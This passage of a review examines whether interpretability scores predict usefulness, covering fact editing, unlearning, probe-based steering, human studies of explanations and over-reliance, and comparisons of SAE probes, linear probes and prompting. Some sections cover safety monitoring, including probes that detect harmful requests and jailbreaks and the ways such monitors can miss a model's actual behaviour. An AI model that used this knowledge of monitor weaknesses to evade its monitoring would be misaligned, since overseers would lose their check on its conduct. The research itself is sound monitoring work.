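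Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is "at best irrelevant" for the most effective steering features, which is a stronger claim than their design supports. The steering score now came from a few selected features, but the description score still covered the whole SAE. The result shows that an SAE's overall description score doesn't predict how well its best features steer. Among those features, the well-described ones might still steer better. The researchers also tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, so luck probably affected the new steering scores, and luck weakens any correlation.

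### Locating a fact and changing it

Researchers had found a similar gap earlier, in work on editing facts. Several editing methods begin by locating the fact inside the model, often with causal tracing. Suppose a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Researchers add random noise to the model's representation of the words "The Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001. They then restore the original activations a few layers at a time and record how much of the lost probability returns:

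tracing effect = (p restored − p noised) / (p original − p noised)

An effect near 1 suggests that those layers carry the fact. ROME, a 2022 editing method, rewrites weights in a single layer. Its developers chose that layer partly because tracing effects were largest around there on average.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested, fact by fact, whether locating a fact in a model shows where to edit it. If it did, edits would work best at the layers where the tracing effect was largest. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, reproduces correctly, and used ROME to replace each with a false one at nine layers. At ROME's default layer, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation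 in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These percentages slightly overstate the case. ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer except the last, so there was hardly any variation for tracing to explain. But when the researchers repeated the test with three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, tracing never explained more than about 3 additional percentage points of the variation. It helped most when they trained the model to give the right answer to the noised prompt, a task that reproduces the conditions of the tracing experiment but has no practical use.

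Hase and colleagues tentatively suggest that a change at one layer can override what several others contributed, because each layer of a transformer adds its result to a running total that later layers read. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Tracing shows where information about a fact passes through the model, but someone editing the fact needs to know where a change will take effect. Hase and colleagues did not conclude that tracing was useless, since it had drawn attention to the last token of the subject's name, and ROME works better when it targets that token.

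A successful edit is also weak evidence that the edited location was the right one. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2024) reports that well-optimized edits to randomly chosen attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) worked about as well as edits to the heads a localization method had picked.

The work above tested whether an answer could be changed, which is a lenient test. A developer who has to remove someone's personal data needs the information to be gone, and later work on this problem, called unlearning, has had more mixed results. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found in controlled experiments that effective unlearning does not depend on changing one particular set of weights. But in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) found that certain localized edits disrupted the underlying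 knowledge more than the other methods tested, which made the unlearning more robust.

One difficulty is that nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a given fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) therefore built models in which the location was known. They further trained two existing models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on text containing invented people's email addresses, phone numbers and other details. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the eligible weights. When training on text about one group, they let only that group's weights change, so the details had to be stored there.

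They then used three existing methods to remove the details of half the groups, and measured whether each method had changed the right weights. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the right set ranks above a randomly chosen weight from outside it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best method, SimNPO, suppressed the addresses almost as well as an "oracle", a simple method that the researchers confined to the right weights. But SimNPO's AUROC was only 0.515, while the oracle's was 0.915. The other two methods try to locate the information before removing it, but they targeted it no better than SimNPO.

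The difference appeared when the researchers trained the models further on other data and checked which deleted information came back. The oracle's deletions of email addresses lasted best. SimNPO and the oracle would have scored nearly the same if judged only by the model's answers.

This is the best evidence so far that knowing the correct location can help, but the conditions were favorable. The researchers confined the details to known weights, and they acknowledge that ordinary training may spread knowledge widely. The oracle also differed from SimNPO in its training objective, not just in location, and SimNPO's deletions of phone numbers and driver's license numbers lasted as well as the oracle's. For now, a developer who only wants to change a model's answer has little reason to use a localization method. One who wants to erase information might benefit from an accurate method, but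 the two tested here were not accurate.

### Reading a property and controlling it

An accurate probe may not show where to steer a model. Even if the probe's weights pick out the direction that separates true statements from false ones, pushing the activations along that direction may have no effect on whether the model treats a statement as true. Suppose a model records the answer to a question in two numbers, u and v, both +1 for yes and −1 for no, and its later layers read only v. A probe that reads only u would be 100% accurate, and no labelled example could reveal that it was reading the wrong number. But changing u would have no effect on the output.

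Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, looked for this pattern during training. The study used eight checkpoints (copies saved during training) from each of six Pythia models, ranging from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. On four kinds of simple question, probes could read the relevant property almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.99, from the first checkpoint onward, which came after 1,000 of 143,000 training steps. At that checkpoint, the largest model's own answers were barely better than chance, at 0.52, and they passed 0.9 only at the end of training.

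Xun then added each probe's direction to the activations and measured how much the model's preference for the right answer changed. For comparison, he did the same with random directions of equal length:

z = (effect of the probe's direction − average effect of random directions) / (standard deviation of the random effects)

In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage, z lay between −2 and 2, so the probe's direction had no more effect than a random one might. Chance alone would put about two of the 48 outside that range. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, z was negative, which means that pushing toward the right answer made it less likely. The one positive effect had disappeared by the next training stage.

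Xun's results show that an almost perfect probe can give no detectable control over a model's behavior, but they are poor evidence that steering usually fails. The study has a single author and uses artificial questions, and a smaller repeat on another model family gave only weak support by the study's own rules. The probes were almost perfect so early in training that they may have picked up an obvious cue in the prompt that the model had not yet learned to use. In the two largest models, the measurement noise was greater than the largest effect found in any model, so small effects could have gone unnoticed. The study also used the simplest form of steering, adding one vector at one layer. Other directions clearly do affect behavior, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature did.

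The same confusion can arise when nobody intervenes in the model. A developer who wants a monitor to predict when a model is about to give a harmful answer may test how well it recognizes harmful requests. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked Llama-3.1-8B for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, and the model refused. A probe trained to recognize harmful requests gave this one a score of 0.998, while a second probe, trained to predict unsafe responses from the prompt alone, gave it 0.069. Both probes were right, but only the second result is evidence about the model's behavior.

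In one set of experiments, the probes distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones better than a pool of language-model judges did (AUROC 0.98 versus 0.90), but they had no advantage in predicting unsafe responses (0.83 versus 0.84). Li and colleagues report flaws in these experiments. The numbering of the test items was correlated with the labels, and some requests appeared in both the training and the test data. In another test, the probes seemed far ahead of the comparison method, but for Llama, response length alone predicted the labels with an AUROC of 0.995.

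A follow-up study fixed the numbering and kept repeated requests together. Probes trained directly on the safety of responses predicted it well, with an AUROC of 0.983 for Llama and between 0.889 and 0.938 for three other models. Llama's probe also worked on harmful requests alone (0.973), so it was not simply detecting harmful requests. Language models supplied the safety labels, so any errors they shared would count as correct answers. Still, activations apparently contain information about what the model will do, and the first probe did not capture it only because its developers had trained it on something else.

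### Why a good score predicts so little

The simplest reason for the weak link is that a score often measures a different property from the one the task needs. A description score depends on which texts activate a feature, while steering depends on how the feature affects the output. A feature that responds only to French text could get a perfect description score but have almost no influence on what the model writes. Another feature might change the output strongly but respond to such a mixture of texts that no short description fits.

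Scores closer to the task predict results better. Selecting features by the change in confidence that Wang and colleagues measured gave 13 to 41% better steering, depending on the model, than the best earlier selection method. The probes trained on responses are another example. However, the change in confidence shows only that a feature has an effect, not what the effect is. A probe for unsafe responses needs labelled responses from the model it will monitor, and it may have to be trained again when the model changes. General-purpose scores are attractive because they avoid this work by leaving out the details of the task.

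A second problem is that an average score can hide a low score on the feature that matters for a task. Suppose a developer wants to reduce flattery and is choosing between two SAEs, each with one flattery feature. The first SAE has an average description score of 0.85, but its flattery feature scores 0.55. The second has an average of 0.75, but its flattery feature scores 0.95. The developer should choose the second, even though its average is lower. In an SAE with 16,000 features, raising the flattery feature's score by 0.4 raises the average by only 0.000025.

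Steering results for the 90 SAEs could depend heavily on a few features. On Gemma-2-2B, the average steering score for randomly chosen features was between 0.12 and 0.14 for all five designs. Selecting features raised it to between 0.24 and 0.52. Even allowing for some luck in the selection, choosing the right features within an SAE mattered much more than choosing the right design. This complicates safety work, where the important features may well be rare. A feature for deliberate deception, for example, would add almost nothing to an average over ordinary text.

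The link weakens further when researchers use the score to decide which methods to keep. Treat a method's score S as the sum of its usefulness U and an unrelated error E. If U and E vary independently across methods, with standard deviations σ_U and σ_E, the correlation between score and usefulness is

r = σ_U / √(σ_U² + σ_E²)

In a young field, some methods work and others don't, so usefulness varies widely. If usefulness has a standard deviation of σ_U = 2 and the score's error has one of σ_E = 1, the correlation r between score and usefulness is 0.89. Once researchers have discarded the methods that don't work, the rest differ less. If σ_U falls to 0.5 and σ_E stays at 1, r falls to 0.45. The same score can therefore identify a method that doesn't work but be a poor guide to which of two good methods is better.

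Researchers who then tune their methods to raise the score make the problem worse, because they can raise it by increasing the error as well as the usefulness. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it their target. Song and colleagues found that blurring an attribution map nearly always improved its ROAR score, though blurring cannot add information about the model. SAE designers could likewise raise description scores by favoring features that respond to single common words. Such features are easy to describe but may be of little use.

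### Losses between the explanation and the result

Even a score that measures the right property describes only the tool, and someone still has to use it. Suppose a tool shows the key fact about a model's behavior in 80% of cases. The investigators consult it in a third of cases, and when they consult it and it shows the fact, they read it correctly half of the time. The tool then leads them to the fact in

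0.80 × 1/3 × 1/2 ≈ 13% of cases

Now suppose its developers improve the tool until it shows the key fact 90% of the time. That would be a large gain on any explanation score, since it halves the failures. The result is

0.90 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 15% of cases

A 10-percentage-point increase in the score has raised the result by less than 2 percentage points. If the investigators instead consulted the original tool twice as often, they would succeed in about 27% of cases, with no change in the score. This is a practical concern because AI auditing agents sometimes fail to use tools that work well.

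The uplift would be smaller than these figures because the investigators would have found some of the same facts without the tool, perhaps by reading transcripts. If that were true of half the cases, the original tool's uplift would be under 7 percentage points, and the improvement would add less than 1 point.

The calculation also assumes that the three rates are independent, and they may not be. Investigators might consult a better tool more often as they learn to trust it, which would strengthen the link between score and result. A better tool may also mislead investigators less often. Suppose that whenever the original tool fails to show the key fact, it shows something false, and that investigators who consult it believe it half the time. They would be misled in about 3% of cases with the original tool and in under 2% with the improved one. If one false accusation does as much harm as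 several missed faults, the rise from 13 to 15% understates the benefit of the better score.

Gains this small are hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 13.3% to 15% at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 7,000 cases for each version of the tool. A study with a few hundred cases or fewer could easily find no relation between score and result even if better explanations help a little.

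## Do explanations help people make better decisions?

An explanation can increase people's satisfaction, their trust in the model, their ability to predict its output, or the accuracy of their decisions. Researchers have measured all four, and it is easy to mistake a gain in one for a gain in another. Satisfaction is how clear or helpful people say the explanation is. Trust is their willingness to rely on the model, measured by asking them or counting how many of its answers they accept. The ability to predict the model, often called simulatability, is how often people correctly guess its output for a new input. Decision accuracy is how often the final decision is right, and it is the outcome that matters to a patient or a loan applicant.

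### How trust can rise while accuracy falls

In the invented example below, a reviewer accepts or rejects 100 yes-or-no answers from a model, of which 70 are right and 30 are wrong. She decides correctly when she accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 70) | 56 | 60 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | 12 | 21 |
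| All answers accepted | 68 | 81 |
| Correct decisions | 74 | 69 |

With the explanation she accepts 13 more answers, but nine of those are wrong, and she makes five more mistakes overall. Researchers call this acceptance of wrong answers over-reliance. If a is the share of the model's answers that are right,

change in accuracy = a × (rise in acceptance of right answers) − (1 − a) × (rise in acceptance of wrong answers)

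By the same formula, an uninformative explanation can improve accuracy. Suppose an explanation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept the model's answer, whether the answer is right or wrong. If the model is right 90% of the time, their accuracy rises by 8 points. If the model is right half the time, accuracy stays the same, and if it is usually wrong, accuracy falls.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed earlier studies in which explanations had raised people's accuracy, and found that in nearly all of them the model alone did better than the people it was helping. In one study of fake reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with the model's help, but the model alone was right 87.0% of the time, so leaving the decisions to the model would have raised accuracy further.

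Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the model were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. Participants who had the model's help all saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted text for the reviews or a short written argument for the LSAT.

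On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the model's answer and confidence, and 88% when the words that most influenced the model were also highlighted. With about 100 people in each group, adding explanations made no significant difference on any task, even when an expert had written them. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explanations lowered accuracy when the model was wrong, which offset the gain when it was right. But on the book reviews, explanations raised accuracy by 5% even when the model was wrong, possibly because most people could spot its mistakes without help.

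### Heatmaps and accuracy

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) reports a similar test with photographs, in which 320 laypeople decided whether an image classifier's label was correct. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence, and most also saw one visual aid.

On ImageNet photographs, people were right 72.4% of the time when they saw only the classifier's confidence, 72.6% with a GradCAM heatmap and 73.9% with a heatmap from a newer method. A heatmap that marked the most eye-catching object, without using the classifier, gave 72.1%. The differences between the heatmaps were not significant. Showing people the three most similar training images from the predicted class was much simpler and worked best, with people right 76.1% of the time.

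However, those three images lowered accuracy on photographs of dog breeds from 61.7% to 57.2%. Two thirds of the labels in these tests were wrong, partly because the researchers had included images altered to fool the classifier. When they left those out and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice, people shown the three images were right 82.9% of the time on dogs, more than with any other aid. The formula predicts this reversal for an aid that mainly makes people accept more labels. Heatmaps also did better on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where they raised accuracy from 84.8% to as much as 88.8%. Whether an explanation appears to help can therefore depend on how many wrong labels the researchers include in the test.

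In the same experiment, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether explanation scores predict people's accuracy. They used three common scores that measure how well a heatmap matches a box people drew around the object. Across 150 correctly labelled images from each dataset, the correlation between a heatmap's score and people's accuracy on that image ranged from −0.12 to 0.22. Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy.

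This is poor support for the score claim, but the test was also weak. Some combinations of image and heatmap had only two viewers, and such noisy accuracy figures pull any correlation toward zero. The classifier was right about all of these images, so the test could not show whether a better heatmap helps people catch the classifier's mistakes. A heatmap that matches the box highlights the object, but the classifier may have used something else in the image.

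### Predicting a model and finding its faults

Heatmaps have a better record at helping people predict a model. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, showed 1,150 people some images with a classifier's outputs, either alone or with a heatmap. The participants then had to predict the classifier's output for new images without any heatmap. This prevents a heatmap from simply giving the answer away. The researchers measured usefulness as

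utility = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them

and averaged it over three rounds of training.

One classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. After the last round, people who had trained without heatmaps predicted its answers correctly 62.9% of the time, compared with 84.1% for those who had trained with GradCAM. GradCAM's utility over the three rounds was 1.34. On a task with two families of leaves, three of the six heatmap methods helped significantly, though by less. None of them helped on a third task, which used two species of fox that the classifier often confused. A control group saw sham heatmaps unrelated to the classifier, which did not help significantly on any task, so the gains did not come just from seeing an extra image.

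Colin and colleagues also compared utility with faithfulness, which they measured with the deletion score. The relation was weak and, if anything, negative, with some of the most faithful methods among the least useful. The negative direction could easily be chance, since each task had only six methods, but the result gives no reason to choose a heatmap method by its deletion score. The visual similarity of the highlighted regions in the two classes predicted utility better. A heatmap shows which part of an image mattered but not which property of it. That is enough when the model relies on snow, but a highlighted fox's ear could matter for its size, shape or color.

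The fault in the husky task was easy to see once a heatmap highlighted it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether people can find a fault without being told to look for it. They trained dog-breed classifiers, some of which relied on a planted cue unrelated to breed. Two hundred people then rated how likely they were to recommend a classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned only some participants that such cues might be present. The table gives the median ratings.

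| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Concept scores measure how much a prediction depends on an idea that the user names, such as stripes. They were the only explanation that led people to reject the faulty model, and only after a warning. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective without a warning, which is right if success means rejecting the model. But heatmaps and concept scores did lower the faulty model's rating by a point while leaving the sound model's at 4, which might be enough to make a careful developer look again. Influential training images lowered both ratings equally, so they raised doubts without helping people tell which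 model was faulty. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful that comparing the explanations of faulty and sound models can reveal unknown cues, but it did not test people.

### Explanations written by language models

The explanations in these older studies mostly highlighted parts of an input. Language models write arguments, which can be more persuasive but can also give the reader something to check.

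In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. The five groups had 25 people each.

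| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| R1's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't quite support their conclusion that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that the other explanations merely persuaded. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points without changing acceptance of wrong ones, which is also an improvement, and it led to as many correct judgments as the arguments for and against. With about 200 judgments in each group, even the largest difference in accuracy, 6.6 points,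 could be due to chance. The one-sided argument best fits their description of an explanation that merely persuades, since people who saw it accepted more right answers and more wrong ones.

People rated the one-sided argument helpful 83.0% of the time and the full reasoning only 56.5% of the time, although accuracy was slightly higher with the full reasoning. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted more answers (86.7% versus 35.6%) and judged fewer correctly (55.8% versus 66.7%) than when they found it unhelpful. A developer who chose explanations by user ratings would have picked the one-sided argument, which led people to accept the most wrong answers.

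Greater trust in a model is not a reliable sign of better decisions either. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when its reasoning was flawed. Those who trusted it more found fewer errors. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) found that people with more trust in an AI system relied on it more but were not significantly more accurate.

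The clearest success with language models comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 people ten LSAT questions each, along with ChatGPT-5's answers, and chose the questions so that 60% of those answers were right. People who saw only the answers were right 48.5% of the time. Those who also saw explanations written by the model were right 72.5% of the time, beating the model's own 60%. The explanations did more than persuade people to agree with the model, because people both accepted more of its right answers (89.2% against 62.5%) and corrected more of its wrong ones (47.5% against 27.5%). People who instead saw explanations written by experts, taken from the earlier study by Bansal and colleagues, were right only 55.5% of the time.

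Each group had just 20 people, and the same researchers found no such benefit on visual puzzles. In the puzzle experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after the AI's answer, and 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

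Other recent trials had results closer to those of the older ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased reliance on the model but not average accuracy, and persuasive ones made people take longer to decide.

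### What the pooled evidence adds

Meta-analyses such as *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026) find that people do better with an AI system and explanations than with no support, but that explanations add little to the AI's answer alone. In that review, studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so explanations may add even less than the results suggest.

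Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In studies that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, person or AI, by 0.35 standard deviations. The gain over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This doesn't prove that the explanations caused the larger gain, because it compares different experiments, which also differed in their tasks and models. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and did not correct for the number of comparisons they made.

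Medical studies often have the same comparison problem. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that diagnosis improved in 23 of 34 studies and that clinicians' trust or confidence rose in 24 of 33 assessments. In one of the studies, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% without AI to 88.5% with an AI system that included heatmaps. This comparison cannot separate the effect of the heatmaps from that of the system's diagnosis.

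### When an answer becomes cheap to check

Explanations help most clearly when they let people check an answer with little effort. Few people can tell whether a model is right when it classifies 8,051 as not prime. If the explanation includes the factors 83 and 97, anyone can check the answer with one multiplication. A heatmap of which digits influenced the model's answer would not help them check it, even if the heatmap were faithful to the model's computation.

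Whether people check an answer also depends on how long checking takes. Suppose a model is wrong 20% of the time and each mistake takes 30 minutes to fix. Someone who accepts every answer unchecked then spends an average of 6 minutes per answer fixing mistakes. If a check takes 10 minutes, it is reasonable to skip it, and an explanation that doesn't shorten the check won't change that. If an explanation cuts the check to one minute, checking becomes worthwhile.

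This would explain several of the results above. Most people can see at a glance whether a photograph resembles three others of the same household object, but not whether it shows the same breed of dog. A reader can follow an argument about an LSAT question and notice a bad step. Evidence that people can consult also seems to help. In a fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants had the source documents. Explanations did not increase over-reliance, and participants often used the documents to catch persuasive but misleading explanations. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites an earlier trial in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while verifiable sources reduced reliance on wrong ones.

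An explanation does not have to be faithful to help people make better decisions. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, R1 answered the question, but DeepSeek V3 wrote the arguments for and against the answer. Those arguments could help people judge the answer, but they contained no evidence about how R1 had reached it. A gain in accuracy from written arguments is therefore evidence for using such arguments, but not necessarily for interpretability.

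Explanations can also teach people when to hand a task over. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments in which some domain experts received an explanation of an AI system's overall logic before making a series of predictions. These experts became better at judging their own ability, which led them to delegate more often and more effectively.

### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

Defenders of explanations reply that many null results come from tasks where no explanation could have helped, because people could either solve the problem themselves or didn't know enough about the subject to understand any explanation. Some studies clearly have this problem. In *ReTrace* (2025), which tested tools for displaying a model's reasoning, people in every group judged 16 or 17 of 18 answers correctly, so there was almost no room for improvement.

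Palod and colleagues designed their experiment to avoid both extremes, and asked people how familiar each problem was. Among people who already knew the answer, accuracy was 80.0% without an explanation and no higher with any of the four kinds of explanation. Among those who thought they could solve the problem with more time, accuracy was 47.4% without an explanation and between 51.8% and 64.0% with one. Among those who could not solve it, accuracy was 46.7% without an explanation and between 51.2% and 58.9% with one. These groups are small, but the pattern is what we would expect if the reply is right.

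*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) refines this reply, arguing that an explanation can improve a decision only if it gives people information that they lack and can use. The researchers reanalyzed the review experiments of Bansal and colleagues and found that the explanations had provided little such information, so the null result was unsurprising. People can already read a beer review themselves, so highlighting its positive words adds almost nothing. In a second dataset, on detecting deceptive text, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. The researchers suggest first testing people without explanations to find out what information they lack.

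The reply explains only some of the null results. On the LSAT questions that Bansal and colleagues used, people and the model were each right about two thirds of the time, which left plenty of room for improvement, but expert explanations still did not help. If explanations help only in a middle range of difficulty, a tool that works for one group of users may do nothing for more expert users, or for the same users once they have learned the task.

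Short experiments may also miss a benefit of explanations, which might gradually teach people when a model tends to fail. To learn this, people need to find out whether their decisions were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reports that only 10 of 74 studies gave participants such feedback. In one of the ten, by Bansal and colleagues, participants saw the correct answer after each of 50 reviews, but explanations still gave them no significant advantage.

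## Do interpretability tools beat simpler ways to detect and steer behavior?

Software can use an interpretability tool to spot harmful requests or change how a model answers, without anyone reading an explanation. The tool's usefulness is easier to test in these cases because researchers can run every competing method on the same prompts and count the errors. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have mostly done worse than simpler methods in these comparisons. Probes have done much better, and Google and Anthropic have both run them on real traffic.

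### Harmful requests under unfamiliar jailbreaks

In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help detect harmful requests, including jailbreaks, which are worded to get past a model's safety training. An ordinary linear probe puts a weight on every number in the activations, so it can easily pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. The team expected a probe restricted to a few SAE features to avoid picking up these differences and to work better on jailbreaks that weren't in its training data.

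They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts, using activations from a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. Some of the harmful prompts used one of four jailbreaks, such as a role-play story. Some of the harmless prompts quoted a harmful request but asked for something innocent, such as a word count. The 3,850 test prompts came from other sources and used two new jailbreaks and two new innocent tasks, one of which was to repeat the text in capitals.

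The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on these unfamiliar prompts. Probes that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training set. With about 20 features, SAE probes fit the training data and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar ones, where the team had expected them to do better. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

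Part of the reason was that the SAE discarded some information about harmful intent. In another experiment, the team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations instead of the originals. AUROC fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

The linear probe was almost perfect on this task, so an SAE could not have beaten it by much. The SAEs also helped the team clean the data. One of the SAE features that best separated the two sets of training prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and similar cues before the comparison. Otherwise the linear probe would presumably have learned them and done worse on the test.

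Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, commented on the post that the experiment tested the wrong thing. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce better detectors, because a detector built from a few concepts won't necessarily work better on new prompts. Smith and colleagues wrote that they were now unsure whether an ideal SAE should have won. But they had chosen the task because they thought SAEs might have an advantage on it, and the SAEs lost by enough to suggest that they lacked the concepts the task needed.

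### Stronger baselines on 113 tasks

Results from one task could be unrepresentative. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) covers 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. It compares SAE probes with five standard classifiers, including logistic regression and a small neural network, all trained on activations from Gemma-2-9B.

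They imagined a practitioner who tries every available method on each task and keeps the one that does best on validation data, which is separate from the final test data. The value of SAEs is then

uplift = test AUROC of the chosen method with SAE probes available − test AUROC of the chosen method without them

The practitioner chooses between methods on validation data because, if they chose by test results, any extra method would seem to help by giving them another chance to be lucky. The uplift from adding SAE probes can therefore be negative. With plenty of balanced training data, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result would have been slightly worse than without SAEs.

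Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder in ways that should favor a small set of meaningful features. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class up to 19 times as common as the other, or flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful average gain at any level of difficulty. When the test examples differed in kind from the training examples, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. For example, one feature that activates on mentions of living rooms detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English sentences but 0.64 in French translations, because it did not respond to the French phrase.

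An earlier Anthropic study had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes. Its probes used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had so far used only the last token. When they let SAE probes use the whole prompt, the share of tasks on which SAEs beat the standard classifiers rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. When they gave the competing classifiers a good way to use the whole prompt too, the share fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent wins had come from using more of the prompt rather than from using SAEs.

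Newer SAE designs may be slightly better for detection. Detection results rose across eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, but the increase was small compared with the variation among SAEs and was not statistically significant.

### Steering compared with a written instruction

The simplest baseline for steering is to prompt the model for the desired behavior. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compared SAEs and other steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning. It rates answers on the same three qualities that Wang and colleagues later used for their 90 SAEs. Prompting worked best, fine-tuning came second, and SAEs were not competitive.

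AxBench tests single answers and fairly simple concepts. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) extends the comparison to reasoning and to agents, which are models that use software tools over several steps. Most of the steering methods it tests compute a direction from the difference in activations between paired examples with and without the desired behavior. The table shows the percentage of correct results for Gemma-2-9B, the only model tested with SAE steering. The "best steering" column uses whichever method did best on each row, which favors steering.

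| Task | No steering | Prompting | Best steering | SAE steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a formatting rule | 0.5 | 89.9 | 34.0 | 19.2 |
| Deciding whether to use a tool | 38.7 | 65.7 | 46.3 | 46.3 |
| Completing the task after that decision | 20.5 | 45.3 | 26.5 | 24.0 |
| Tool use over several turns | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Mathematics problems | 50.4 | 47.9 | 51.1 | 49.6 |
| Recognizing unsafe actions | 33.8 | 48.9 | 51.1 | 33.8 |

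Prompting has its largest lead on formatting rules, such as writing in lowercase or using no commas. The pattern held on the other two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, where prompting succeeded more than 90% of the time and no steering method passed 40%. No steering method got any of the three models to end even one answer with "Hope this helps!", as one rule required. A constant push in one direction can make a whole answer more casual or cheerful but is poorly suited to producing particular words at a particular point.

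Steering did better where prompting was weak, though the gains were small. On Qwen, the best of five steering methods solved 84.3% of 280 mathematics problems, compared with 79.3% with a prompt and 81.4% without steering, a gain of eight problems over the unsteered model. The same steering directions gave inconsistent results on problems from other competitions. Three of the five methods raised Qwen's score on one competition from 3 correct answers out of 30 to 7 or 8, but none raised its score on another.

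Steering also beat prompting at multi-turn tool use on all three models, but only by 63 successes to 57 out of 600 on Qwen, 42 to 28 on Llama, and 7 to 6 on Gemma. The best steering method beat prompting at recognizing unsafe actions on Qwen and Gemma, but no method on any model did much better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

Interpretability-based steering can also damage other abilities. On Llama, one method shortened the model's written reasoning by 22.8%, but accuracy fell from 50.6% to 33.8%. A prompt shortened the reasoning by 29.6%, with accuracy at 47.2%.

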